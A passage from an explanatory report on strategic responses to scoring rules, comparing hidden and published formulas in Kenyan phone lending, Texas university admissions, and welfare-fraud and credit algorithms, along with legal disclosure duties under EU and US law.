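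### Gaming a formula with and without seeing it

The most direct comparison of a hidden and a published rule comes from Kenya, where phone apps lend money based on how people use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app that imitates these lenders and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to use it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app made weekly payments based on what people's phone use suggested about them. One offer was up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for people the app predicted were high earners.

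The researchers randomly assigned people to a hidden or a published version of each offer. Everyone knew what the app was trying to guess and how much they could earn, but only people given the published version saw the formula. In an example from the online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues (2026), the payment starts at 200 shillings. It falls by 1 shilling for every 10 texts a person sends and by another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and rises by 5 for every 10 calls they make.

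Focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the researchers rounded the weights. They also gave participants sliders that showed what different phone habits would earn. This was more help with the formula than most people get with a published score.

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. People who had to guess the rule tended to do the opposite, making 4.7 fewer calls and sending 12.5 more texts a week. People who saw the formula made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern was similar across all the characteristics the app was meant to predict. The share of estimated changes that went in the direction the rule rewarded was 38.5% when the formula was hidden and 75.4% when it was published.

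The researchers also compared a standard rule, which assumes that people will not respond to it, with a robust rule, which allows for the gaming the researchers expect. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, which is the gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid given people's real characteristics.

| | Hidden | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
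| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised the error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead left the error 9.3% higher than under the hidden standard rule. In every case the error was about as large as the average payment, because phone use predicted people's characteristics only weakly.

Even the robust rule was more accurate when it was hidden, so the price of opacity was negative, whereas it was usually positive in the simulations by Ghalme and colleagues. One reason may be that the app paid for each point, so nobody could lose everything by stopping just short of a cut-off. Participants also had little chance to learn the hidden rule, because the researchers never gave anyone the hidden version for a characteristic after showing them its formula.

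Real lenders can't rely on this. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. Ordinary customers also form ideas about the rules. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for keeping savings in a mobile account.

Björkegren and colleagues' main results concern total accuracy, not the gap between groups. But they did estimate how easy different people found it to change their phone habits. People who described themselves as skilled with technology found it about 9% easier, and people at the 90th percentile of ease found it twice as easy as people at the 10th.

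The score gap that the models predict can be calculated from these estimates. For a feature with weight w and cost a, the baseline gain is w²/a points. The table shows this gain for the two rules for guessing income, using the estimated costs for someone who is not skilled with technology. A point is worth one US cent.

| Feature | Cost (a) | Standard weight | Gain | Robust weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
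| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.81 | 0.542 | 0.61 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | 4.46 | −0.107 | 0.33 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | 0.26 |
| Total | | | 5.39 | | 1.20 |

Most of the gain under the standard rule comes from sending fewer texts, because texting is the easiest habit to change. A skilled user would gain 9% more in total, so the score gap would be about 0.5 cents a week under the standard rule and 0.1 cents under the robust one. Both are trivial next to an average payment of more than $3. But the robust rule, which stays public, reduces the gap by almost four fifths because it gives less weight to things people can easily change. As with a vaguer rule, both groups gain less from gaming, but neither wastes effort on a wrong guess.

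### One simple rule in Texas, with two effects

Since 1998, Texas has guaranteed a place at any of its public universities to students who finish in the top tenth of their class at a high school in the state. It adopted the rule after a court decision ended affirmative action there. Between 1995 and 1997, the share of black, Hispanic and Native American students fell from 20% to 16% at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin), the most selective of these universities. Because every school has its own top tenth, strong students at poor schools get the same guarantee as strong students at rich ones.

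Students can game the rule by choosing a school with weaker competition. In *Jockeying for Position*, Cullen, Long and Reback compared the school choices of three year groups from before the rule and three from after it. They rated each high school by the eighth-grade exam result a student needed to be in its top tenth, then checked whether students who stood to gain from an easier school began to choose one.

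At least 5% of students with both a reason and an opportunity to do this did so. In an earlier version of the paper, Cullen, Long and Reback (2011) put the share as high as 25%. These students typically went to their neighbourhood school instead of a more competitive one, such as a magnet school, which draws students from a wider area. The 5% is probably an underestimate because it leaves out families who moved house or chose a different school before eighth grade.

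Whatever their own race, the students who switched schools typically took guaranteed places from minority students. Suppose a student who would rank fifteenth in a class of 100 at a magnet school moves to a neighbourhood school of the same size and ranks fifth. The student who would have ranked tenth there now ranks eleventh and loses the guarantee. Schools with weaker results tend to have more minority students, so the student who loses the place is often from a minority.

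The minority share of guaranteed places stays the same if the newcomer also belongs to a minority, but falls if the newcomer is white. The share can therefore fall even if minority students switch more often than white students, as they apparently did. The 2011 version of the paper concluded that minority students had more opportunities to switch and were more likely to do so, according to a passage quoted in The Unbroken Window's blog post *Unintended Consequences Episode 10598344* (2011).

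Cullen and colleagues measured a gap between groups as well as total gaming. The effect on the gap was negligible, because few students had both an incentive and an opportunity to switch high schools. The incentive has grown since then, because automatic admissions have come to fill most of the places at UT Austin.

The rule also means that applicants with a guarantee don't have to guess how UT Austin will judge them. For applicants outside the top tenth, the university combines an academic score with a personal score that covers essays and individual circumstances. It lists what goes into the personal score but has never published the weights.

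Kapor (2024), in *Transparency and Percent Plans*, estimated the effect of this certainty using a survey of 4,143 students from 2002, university records and a model of how students apply. The paper estimated that the rule raised top-tenth students' chance of attending UT Austin or Texas A&M, the state's two flagship universities, by 9.1 percentage points, with about two thirds of the increase coming from better information rather than from an improvement in students' actual chances of admission.

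To separate the two, Kapor compared students just inside and just outside the top tenth. Students with top exam scores would almost certainly get in without the guarantee, so if they are still more likely to apply when they have it, they probably hadn't known how good their chances were. This explanation also fits admissions figures from before the rule. Cullen and colleagues calculated that UT Austin rejected only 3% of its top-tenth applicants from Texas between 1992 and 1997.

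Students at poorer schools had been the least certain about how universities would judge them. The students the rule brought in were more likely to come from low-income schools, and earned better grades, than the students they displaced. Kapor also simulated a guarantee based on the weights universities already gave to grades, test scores and other recorded facts. It improved academic results too, which suggests that the benefit came from clarity rather than the use of class rank.

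This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how disclosure changes the gap between better-informed and less-informed groups. The result matches the models' prediction that precise disclosure helps the less-informed group. But the guarantee changed the rule itself as well as what students knew about it, and Kapor needs a model to separate the two effects. Kapor also finds that the rule did not provide meaningful affirmative action for minority applicants, so a gain for poorer schools was not the same as a gain for minorities.

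Places at these universities are limited, so students outside the top tenth faced stiffer competition. By 2009, 81% of the students at UT Austin had got in automatically. Kapor cites research by Black and colleagues on students from schools that had traditionally sent many students there. Those who lost places went to other universities, and their graduation rates and earnings did not fall. The gain to students from poor schools therefore seems to have done the others little harm.

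### Reacting to a score without knowing the rule

Some people learn their score but not how the decision-maker calculated it. Bauer and Gill (2023) studied this in an experiment with five treatments, including showing people scores that were fundamentally wrong. People's behaviour moved towards the score they saw, which made wrong predictions more accurate.

Bauer and Gill's results are consistent with two explanations. One is anchoring, where people treat a number they have seen as a starting point for their own choices. The other is moral wiggle room, where a score gives people an excuse to behave worse than they otherwise would. Part of the effect appeared only when the score came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

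The models of strategic learning leave this reaction out, because their applicants respond only to the rule's weights and how hard it is to change their features. The reaction also differs from gaming, because people who game a rule try to raise their scores, while these participants moved towards a score whether or not it was right. If a rule underrated one group, telling its members their scores might lead them to act in ways that seem to confirm the error. This is only a possibility, because Bauer and Gill report effects on scored people in general, not on gaps between groups.

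### How the evidence compares with the models

The table shows which levels of disclosure each study compared and whether it measured a gap.

| Study | Levels of disclosure compared | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Camacho and Conover (Colombia) | Officials without the formula, officials with it | Not measured, only differences between municipalities |
| Banerjee and colleagues (Indonesia) | No question about an item, a question about it | Averages over all households |
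| Björkegren and colleagues (Kenya) | Hidden formula, published formula | Ease of gaming by technical skill |
| Cullen and colleagues (Texas) | Before and after a simple public rule | Minority share of guaranteed places |
| Kapor (Texas) | Unclear judgement, guaranteed place | Students from poorer and richer schools |
| Bauer and Gill | Scores disclosed or not | Not reported |

None of these studies measures how the gap between groups changes with how precisely a rule is revealed, so they don't test the models' central prediction that the utility gap shrinks and can even reverse as a rule becomes vaguer. Nobody in these studies received a noisy description with a known amount of error. Nobody measured what each group put into responding either, so the data allow comparisons of the groups' scores or places but not of their net gains.

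The Kenyan results support one of the models' assumptions, that people who lack the details often change the wrong things. They fit less well with the model of naive people, whose mistakes cancel out on average. When people in Kenya couldn't see the formula, their average change was more often in the wrong direction, as though they shared a mistaken idea. This is closer to the model in which people start with a prior, specifically one that is largely backwards.

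The Texas results show why a model that leaves out competition can be wrong about the gap between groups. In the loan example, the group that finds it easier to respond always gains more points from a published rule. In Texas, minority students had more opportunities to switch schools, but gaming still lowered their share of the guaranteed places because most of the students who lost places were also minority students. Predicting the gap therefore requires knowing whom each successful applicant displaces as well as who can respond most easily.

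The results from Colombia and Indonesia show that how hard it is to change a feature depends on who records it and whether anyone checks it. In the models, each group has a cost matrix that stays the same whatever the decision-maker discloses. In Colombia, however, disclosure made it easier for officials, rather than applicants, to produce false records. A household's chance of a lower score may therefore have depended less on its own resources than on how much the local mayor needed votes.

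None of these studies looked at job applicants tailoring their CVs to AI screening software. The nearest evidence is the Kenyan finding that people with technical skills could change their phone habits 9% more easily, but rewriting a CV is a very different task. AI writing tools could narrow the gap by helping applicants who write poorly, or widen it if only some applicants can afford the better ones. A test would need to record which applicants had the tools, what they knew about the screener and who got interviews.

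## Could a decision-maker measure enough to choose the right level of disclosure?

A decision-maker probably could not measure enough to close the gap between groups. An experiment can show how hard a feature is to change for people in general, but it is harder to measure how that difficulty differs between groups, or what people believe about a rule before they are told anything. People can also compare what they were told, which can leave a wider gap than publishing the full rule would. Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that partial disclosure may be harder to put into practice than revealing everything or nothing.

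### Each group's costs

In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues measured the cost of changing phone habits by paying people to change one habit at a time. One offer paid 3 shillings for every evening text. They randomly assigned the offers and payment rates. A person with cost parameter a who earns w for each extra text sends w/a more texts, so dividing w by the average increase gives a.

This worked well for comparing habits. People's responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as the model's cost formula implies. The researchers also estimated the costs as if they had seen each person in only one week, as a bank might if each customer applied once, and the estimates for the various habits were almost the same.

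The difference between groups was much less certain. In the full data, people skilled with technology found it 9% easier than other people to change their habits. With one week of data per person, the average estimate was that they found it about 20% harder, and the range within one standard deviation of that average ran from less than a third as easy to more than twice as easy.

If the bank overestimates every cost by the same factor, it still finds that the gap closes at σ ≈ 0.674 for naive people, because the factor cancels out. But if it gets one group's costs wrong, it chooses the wrong σ.

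Asking people to guess how hard it is to change each behavior is cheaper than running an experiment, but less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers how a typical person would respond to each payment. Their answers implied that an extra call was only 1.4 times as hard as an extra text, while the estimate from the experiment was about 14 times.

Cost estimates can also go out of date. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a college whose own decisions change how hard it is for applicants to alter their test scores and activities. In its simulations, a rule that accounted for this was more accurate than one that didn't. Similarly, if a bank published its weights, firms might start selling help with raising scores, which would make it easier for people who can pay to raise theirs.

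### Beliefs before the disclosure

An applicant with cost a who changes a feature by d is acting as if the feature's weight were a × d. For example, a lower-cost applicant, whose cost is 1, seems to believe the weight on unused credit is 1.5 if she adds 1.5 units of it. But any error in the bank's estimate of her cost carries over to its estimate of the weight she believes. If the bank thinks her cost is 2, it will conclude that she believes the weight is 3.

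The bank can infer the spread γ from how far people change their minds. For example, if the changes imply that people gave a disclosure with σ = 1 a weight of 0.8, then γ is 2.

A bank could tell naive applicants from Bayesian ones by randomly giving them disclosures of different precision. Naive applicants make the same average change at every σ. If applicants are Bayesian, with the prior (0.5, 2) and a spread of 0.5, a lower-cost applicant adds an average of 0.5 units of unused credit when σ is 0 and about 1.47 when σ is 0.674. To run this test, the bank would have to mislead some real applicants.

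### Group membership

A bank may not know which group an applicant belongs to. Björkegren and colleagues needed to know who was skilled with technology only among the people they used to estimate costs, not everyone they later scored. A bank could similarly recruit volunteers who state their group, then choose one σ for all applicants, but the volunteers might not be typical of their groups.

Suppose the bank guesses people's groups and makes random mistakes, so that 20% of the people it places in each group really belong to the other. Every measured difference between the groups then shrinks to 60% of its true size, so the bank would estimate the utility gap under full publication at 0.125 instead of 0.208. It would still choose σ ≈ 0.674, because both parts of the formula shrink equally. But real mistakes are rarely random. If the bank guesses from postcodes, the higher-cost people it misplaces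 probably live in richer areas and have lower costs than the rest of their group.

### How people use a complete description

People may not respond as the model assumes, even when they have a full and truthful description of the scoring rule. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, recruited 100 Americans through the survey site Prolific. Each participant advised a family member on how to spend 10 hours preparing a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the exact weight of each feature, such as the résumé and the cover letter. The first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each.

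The researchers randomly assigned people to a version with two or four features, and with similar or very different weights.

| Version | Best answer | All 10 hours on one feature | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four features, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two features, different weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four features, different weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

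Most people found the best answer when the weights were similar, but only 6 of 48 did when they differed. In both versions with different weights, the best answer put 8 hours into the most important feature. On average, people gave that feature 2.1 hours too few with two features and 4.1 too few with four. With four features, 18 of the 24 participants wasted time on the least important one, the LinkedIn profile.

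Ebrahimi and colleagues describe this with a formula from psychology that pulls large and small weights closer together. With the mildest distortion that fits the two-feature answers, an applicant in the loan example would treat the weights of 1 and 0.5 as about 0.86 and 0.64. This would reduce utility by 0.016 for a lower-cost applicant and 0.006 for a higher-cost applicant, narrowing the utility gap under full publication from 0.208 to 0.199. The change is small, but the distortion was stronger with four features, and real scores often have more than four.

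Some people also put extra hours into the résumé, which started with a lower score than the cover letter, even when both counted about the same. In the linear model, a feature's starting level doesn't affect how much people should change it.

The task was hypothetical, each version had only about 25 participants, and the study didn't compare social groups. Nobody received a noisy description either, so the results can't show whether people are naive or Bayesian.

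*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds other biases to the model, such as feeling the effort of a change more strongly than the reward. In the loan example, an applicant who counts every cost double makes changes half as large. Someone whose costs really are twice as high would behave the same way, so an experiment like the one in Kenya couldn't distinguish the two.

A bank that ignores such biases can make its rule too strict. The earlier bank with a cut-off of 0.75 relies on creditworthy people who start between 0.5 and 0.75 to raise their figures. If 40% of them decide it isn't worth the trouble, the bank wrongly refuses 10% of all applicants. Lv and colleagues tested their method on datasets, not with real applicants.

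### What a wrong assumption does to the gap

Suppose the bank assumes that everyone is naive and sets σ at 0.674. The table shows what happens if one of its assumptions is wrong.

| What is really true | Net gain, lower-cost group | Net gain, higher-cost group | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 |
| The higher-cost group's cost for repayment is 2, not 4 | 0.034 | 0.102 | −0.068 |
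| The higher-cost group's cost for unused credit is 1.5, not 3 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.034 |
| People are Bayesian, with prior mean (0.5, 2) and spread 0.5 | −0.162 | −0.019 | −0.143 |

The mistake about beliefs does more damage than a twofold error in one cost. These Bayesian people initially greatly overestimate how much unused credit matters, and a vague disclosure only partly corrects them. The gap would have closed at σ ≈ 0.48, and at σ = 0.674 both groups would have been better off ignoring the score.

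A decision-maker that can't measure the inputs precisely could plan for a range of possible values. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, recommend this for designing accept-or-reject rules. They prove that for any error in the assumed costs, there is some population on which a rule that looks perfect under those costs does no better than chance. They built that population to be as damaging as possible, so the result describes the worst case rather than predicting what will happen.

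If the bank applied the same idea to disclosure and couldn't tell whether people were naive or Bayesian with the prior above, it could choose σ ≈ 0.56. The gap would then be 0.063 in either case, favouring the lower-cost group if people were naive and the higher-cost group if they were Bayesian. But in the Bayesian case, the lower-cost group would still have a negative net gain.

### Applicants who compare notes

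In Avasarala and colleagues' model, each applicant's disclosure has its own random error, so applicants can reduce the error by averaging their disclosures. The average of n disclosures has an error of σ/√n, so ten applicants who do this cut the error from 0.674 to 0.213.

| Who averages ten disclosures | Net gain, lower-cost group | Net gain, higher-cost group | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 |
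| Both groups | 0.341 | 0.153 | 0.188 |
| Lower-cost group only | 0.341 | 0.034 | 0.307 |

If both naive groups pool their disclosures, they recover most of what they lost to the noise, and most of the gap returns. If only the lower-cost group pools, the gap is wider than the 0.208 under full publication. It reaches 0.227 even if each lower-cost applicant averages her own disclosure with those of only two friends.

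The groups are unlikely to pool their disclosures equally. A credit adviser with ten clients can compare ten disclosures, and a test-preparation company may have hundreds, but both charge for their help. Friends and relatives can compare theirs for free if enough of them have applied. In Texas, students at poorer schools were the least certain how universities would judge them, which suggests that they had fewer such sources. Geary and Gouk found the same weakness in hidden rules.

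People can also pool disclosures over time if the bank keeps the same rule and sends a new noisy disclosure of it each year. If they averaged the yearly disclosures the way applicants in Shao and colleagues' model average past rules, with a memory factor of 0.9, a long history would be as informative as 19 separate disclosures.

The bank can't solve the problem by adding more noise. To offset ten-way pooling it would need σ ≈ 2.13, and anyone who acted on a single disclosure would then lose heavily, by an average of 3.03 in the lower-cost group and 1.16 in the higher-cost group. Giving everyone the same noisy description would leave nothing to average, but the gap between the groups would then depend on a single random draw.

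### Three alternatives to vagueness

The decision-maker could instead publish the exact weights and narrow the gap in another way. The table shows three ways to do this in the loan example.

| Approach | Net gain, lower-cost group | Net gain, higher-cost group | Utility gap | What the bank has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights only | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.208 | Nothing about applicants |
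| Add noise, σ = 0.674, naive people | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 | Both groups' costs, how people respond, who pools |
| Pay half of the higher-cost group's costs | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.042 | Who needs the money |
| Drop unused credit from the rule | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Which features are easy to change |
| Help a higher-cost group that misreads the weights | 0.375 | 0.094 → 0.167 | 0.281 → 0.208 | Who misunderstands the rule |

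**Lowering costs** does the most for the higher-cost group, but it is expensive. Paying half of the costs takes 0.333 per person and raises each person's net gain by only 0.167. The rest of the money pays for changes that are worth less in points than they cost. The subsidy could still be worthwhile if the changes are real improvements, such as paying bills on time, but not if people open cards they never use. As in the earlier subsidy example, the benefit can also disappear if the bank responds by raising its cut-off.

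**Using features that are hard to fake** needs less precise measurement than adding noise. Björkegren and colleagues report that in Kenya, rules designed this way reduced the loss of accuracy from publishing by 59%. They also calculated that such a rule's typical error in predicting income, once published, would be $3.64 if they had relied on the surveys' inaccurate estimates of the costs of faking features, compared with $3.59 using measured costs and $3.88 for an ordinary rule. In a simulation from an earlier version of the work, assuming costs twice as high as the true ones raised the average squared error from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with 3,961 for an ordinary rule.

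A feature that is hard for everyone to change also contributes little to the gap. If unused credit cost the two groups 20 and 60 to change instead of 1 and 3, its contribution to the utility gap would fall from 0.083 to 0.004. But dropping a feature can make the score less accurate, and in this example it lowers the higher-cost group's net gain from 0.167 to 0.125.

**Targeted help** makes nobody worse off, but it removes only the part of the gap that comes from misunderstanding. In the table, the higher-cost group misreads the published weights with a typical error of 0.5, and good advice restores its full gain. If the bank offered the help to everyone, it would not need to record group membership, but better-off applicants might be more likely to use it. The bank could base this help on the rounded weights and sliders in the Kenyan app.

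Efthymiou and colleagues study a remedy that gives both groups equal reason to make worthwhile changes. A bank that lacks the information to choose σ would find this remedy no easier to apply, because it also requires estimates of each group's costs and of what each group knows about the rule.

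## When does the risk of gaming justify secrecy, and what must be disclosed by law?

The risk of gaming justifies hiding a feature only if people can easily change it and it is weakly related to what the decision-maker wants to know. That risk rarely justifies hiding the whole rule. European law lets a lender explain its score in general terms, but probably doesn't let it include deliberate errors. American law requires less disclosure, mainly the principal reasons for a refusal. Both probably prohibit a bank from describing its rule more vaguely to one racial group than to another.

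### What has to be true before disclosure causes gaming

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that disclosure would lead people to game far fewer rules than companies and governments often claim.

Their main example is a formula that helps a parole board decide whom to release. The board wants to know who will commit a violent crime, but it has no data on that, so the formula predicts who will be arrested again. It uses features such as earlier arrests and behaviour in prison, taken from official records. Prisoners can change their own behaviour, but they can't change the board's decision to predict arrests and can rarely alter the records. The board can therefore publish what it predicts and where its data come from without helping anyone game the formula. Critics need this information because arrests also depend on where the police patrol.

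In a later article, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, set out four conditions. A disclosure can cause serious gaming only if all of them hold:

1. The rule measures what matters imperfectly enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
3. The better decision is worth more to people than the cost of the change.
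4. The change raises the score without making the person better qualified or correcting a mistake in the rule.

If a bank used age in its loan score, publishing the weight on age would fail condition 2. In the running example, only the weight on unused credit can meet all four conditions. The weight on repayment fails condition 4, because paying bills on time makes someone a safer borrower.

Condition 4 is narrower than the definition of gaming used so far, because it excludes people who already deserve the favourable decision. Cofone and Strandburg call what these people do error correction. For example, a qualified woman might remove signs of her sex from her CV because the screening software marks women down. The creditworthy applicants who raised their figures to reach the bank's cut-off of 0.75 would not be gaming in this sense either, although their effort did not make them better borrowers.

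Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a decision-maker can usually disclose the features it uses without their weights, as banks and credit bureaus do. People then know what counts, but not which changes would help most. The Kenyan experiment supports this, but not knowing which changes would help most can also stop creditworthy people from reaching a cut-off.

The argument is weakest on false records. Cofone and Strandburg expect these to be rare, because decision-makers can take their data from third parties and few people can hack a database. In Colombia, though, the false records seem to have come from local officials who wanted votes. A decision-maker therefore needs to ask whether applicants can change each feature, who records it, and what the recorder gains from the result.

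### Accurate rules, poor rules and the hard cases between

The 2026 article classifies rules by the type of error they produce. A false positive is a favourable decision for someone who didn't deserve it, and a false negative is a refusal of someone who deserved approval.

Accurate rules are usually hard to game. Suppose a charity wants staff who are devoted to community service, so it favours applicants who have volunteered for ten hours a week over five years. Few people without that devotion would do so much unpaid work just to get the job, so the charity can publish the rule. If it accepted a single stint of ten hours, many more people would qualify without caring about the work. That rule would be easy to game, but it would also be a poor measure of devotion even if it were kept secret.

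Rules that are accurate only by coincidence are an exception. Police who know where a gang meets can identify its members by watching the door, but the gang can move as soon as it finds out. Cofone and Strandburg consider such cases rare and would require the decision-maker to explain why its rule is so fragile. Such cases may be more common in machine learning, which uses any pattern that predicts the outcome, whether or not there is a reason for it. In Wang and colleagues' hiring model, for example, the hidden feature was wearing glasses, which predicted talent only while nobody knew that it counted.

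Gaming can't make a poor rule much less accurate. Suppose half of 100 applicants are qualified, and the rule accepts 30 of the qualified and 20 of the unqualified, so it is right about 60 people. If publishing the rule let everyone in, it would be right about 50, and 20 of the 50 newly accepted people would be qualified. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is no reason to keep such a rule secret. That is too quick when accepting an unqualified person does great harm, but improving the rule then matters more than keeping it secret.

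The hard cases between these extremes involve rules that are good enough to protect but loose enough to game. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best one available, because a better one would be too expensive or impossible to build. They would still check the decision-maker's claim against its record. If a lender already approves many people who default, it evidently tolerates undeserved approvals, so its fear that gaming would add more is suspect. If it approves few such people but refuses many who would repay, its fear is more believable, but many applicants could also use the information to correct the lender's mistakes.

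### Who should have to prove what

Decision-makers have reasons for secrecy other than preventing gaming. Cofone and Strandburg describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another that can't see how well it does the job. Here the public relies on banks and agencies to decide accurately and without discrimination. Banks and agencies can use secrecy to hide a cheap or biased rule, with the risk of gaming as a respectable excuse.

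They would therefore require decision-makers in every important setting to publish how often the rule makes each kind of mistake about each group, and what share of each group gets a favourable decision. These figures don't show an applicant what to change. If they differ sharply between groups, the burden of proof moves to the decision-maker, which has to justify the difference or reveal more, in stages.

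An average can hide such a difference. In one of their examples, a rule that is 90% accurate overall is 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another. This is possible if the second group makes up about 22% of the people scored.

Two groups can also have the same error rate but different kinds of error. In Hu and colleagues' example with a published cut-off of 0.64, the bank misjudges about 9% of each group if starting scores are spread evenly. The errors are all undeserved acceptances in the lower-cost group and all undeserved refusals in the higher-cost group. Cofone and Strandburg regard this pattern as an especially strong warning sign.

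But in that example the bank is neither biased nor careless. The mistakes come from unequal costs, and the rule is already public, so more disclosure would not help. A difference in errors is therefore a good reason to start an inquiry, but not to assume its outcome.

Error rates are also hard to measure, especially for people whom a lender refused. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a decision-maker that cannot estimate its own mistakes should not use the rule for important decisions, and that regulators can still compare how often each group receives favourable decisions. This comparison is weaker evidence than error rates, because the share of qualified people may differ between groups.

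Either comparison requires knowing who belongs to which group, and companies often avoid recording that information. Getting it has become somewhat easier in the EU. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of changes made in July 2026, the amended AI Act extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### When disclosure helps the stronger group

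Cofone and Strandburg concede that disclosing a rule can widen the gap between groups that disclosure was meant to close. They define the dominant group as the one with more power or social standing. If a rule is more accurate for that group, it should be harder for its members to game. But those members may have more money and better advice, so they could still gain more from seeing the rule, at least until the decision-maker improves it.

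In the loan example, the lower-cost group's advantage under full publication lasts as long as the rule and the difference in costs do.

Their remedy is to tell different audiences different things.

| Audience | What it would learn |
|---|---|
| The public | Errors and decisions by group, what the rule predicts, where the data come from, and features that nobody can game |
| People being scored | Enough to correct mistakes and become better qualified |
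| An auditor, regulator or court | The whole rule, including the parts that people could game |

In the loan example, the bank could publish the weight on repayment and show the weight on unused credit only to an auditor. Suppose applicants then assume that unused credit has no weight. The lower-cost group has a net gain of 0.25 and the higher-cost group 0.125, so the utility gap is 0.125 instead of 0.208. Both groups gain less than under full publication, but they lose only what they would have gained by opening cards they don't use. Applicants also don't waste effort responding to a false figure, as they do when the bank adds noise.

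This works only while neither group knows the secret. If the lower-cost group learns the other weight from financial advisers, its net gain returns to 0.375 while the higher-cost group's stays at 0.125. The gap is then 0.25, wider than if the bank had published everything.

Another weakness, according to Cofone and Strandburg, is that auditors and regulators have their own interests. An auditor may be lenient with the company that pays it, and a government agency is better placed to check private firms than to check other parts of the government.

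### Public bodies that refused to disclose

Governments often refuse disclosure because of the risk of gaming. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement guidelines if releasing them could help people evade the law. According to Cofone and Strandburg, New York City officials have made the gaming argument even about the lottery that assigns pupils to schools, which combines priority rules with random numbers. Parents could perhaps change which schools they apply to, but not their child's random number.

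**United States.** The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns to decide which ones to audit. It keeps the formula and people's scores secret, arguing that any disclosure would help tax evaders. Cofone and Strandburg note that judges have accepted this argument. In 2023, researchers from Stanford University and the US Treasury, among others, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the difference arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The IRS selects many of those audits with other software, so the finding reflects its secret methods as a whole more than this formula.

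Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has withheld details of the models it uses to find benefit fraud, arguing that the details would help fraudsters. In December 2024 The Guardian reported on an internal assessment of one of these systems, which vets claims for universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request. The assessment found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the system recommended for investigation. The released version did not identify which age groups or nationalities the system picked out too often. The department said that its staff make the final decision in each case.

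Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, uses an algorithm to choose which parents to investigate when they claim benefit for staying at home with a sick child. It refused to give journalists details that might help people avoid detection. In November 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis showing that the algorithm had disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. The analysis used data that a government inspectorate had collected.

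In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI combined records from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model secret because people could adjust their behaviour if they knew it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Officials had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods, and the court saw a risk that it would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. No figures on group differences emerged, because the model stayed secret.

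These cases show that secrecy made the differences hard to find. In the three cases where evidence emerged, it came from people with access to official data or from the agency's own analysis. The cases don't show that secrecy caused the differences, or that publishing the models would have been harmless.

Cofone and Strandburg think that publishing only the results for each group would have been safe, because such figures reveal nothing that people could change. That is more convincing for loans than for fraud. Their 2019 article also describes the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's suggestion that if people learn the IRS concentrates on a certain group, those outside it may feel safe and cheat more, without needing to change any feature. A fraud agency therefore has some reason to be careful with detailed figures, but it could still give them to an inspectorate, as Sweden's did.

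### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The right applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

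The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

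An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman should receive the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check them against. The Court of Justice instead ruled that the company must briefly and clearly explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied". Neither a complicated formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. It may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

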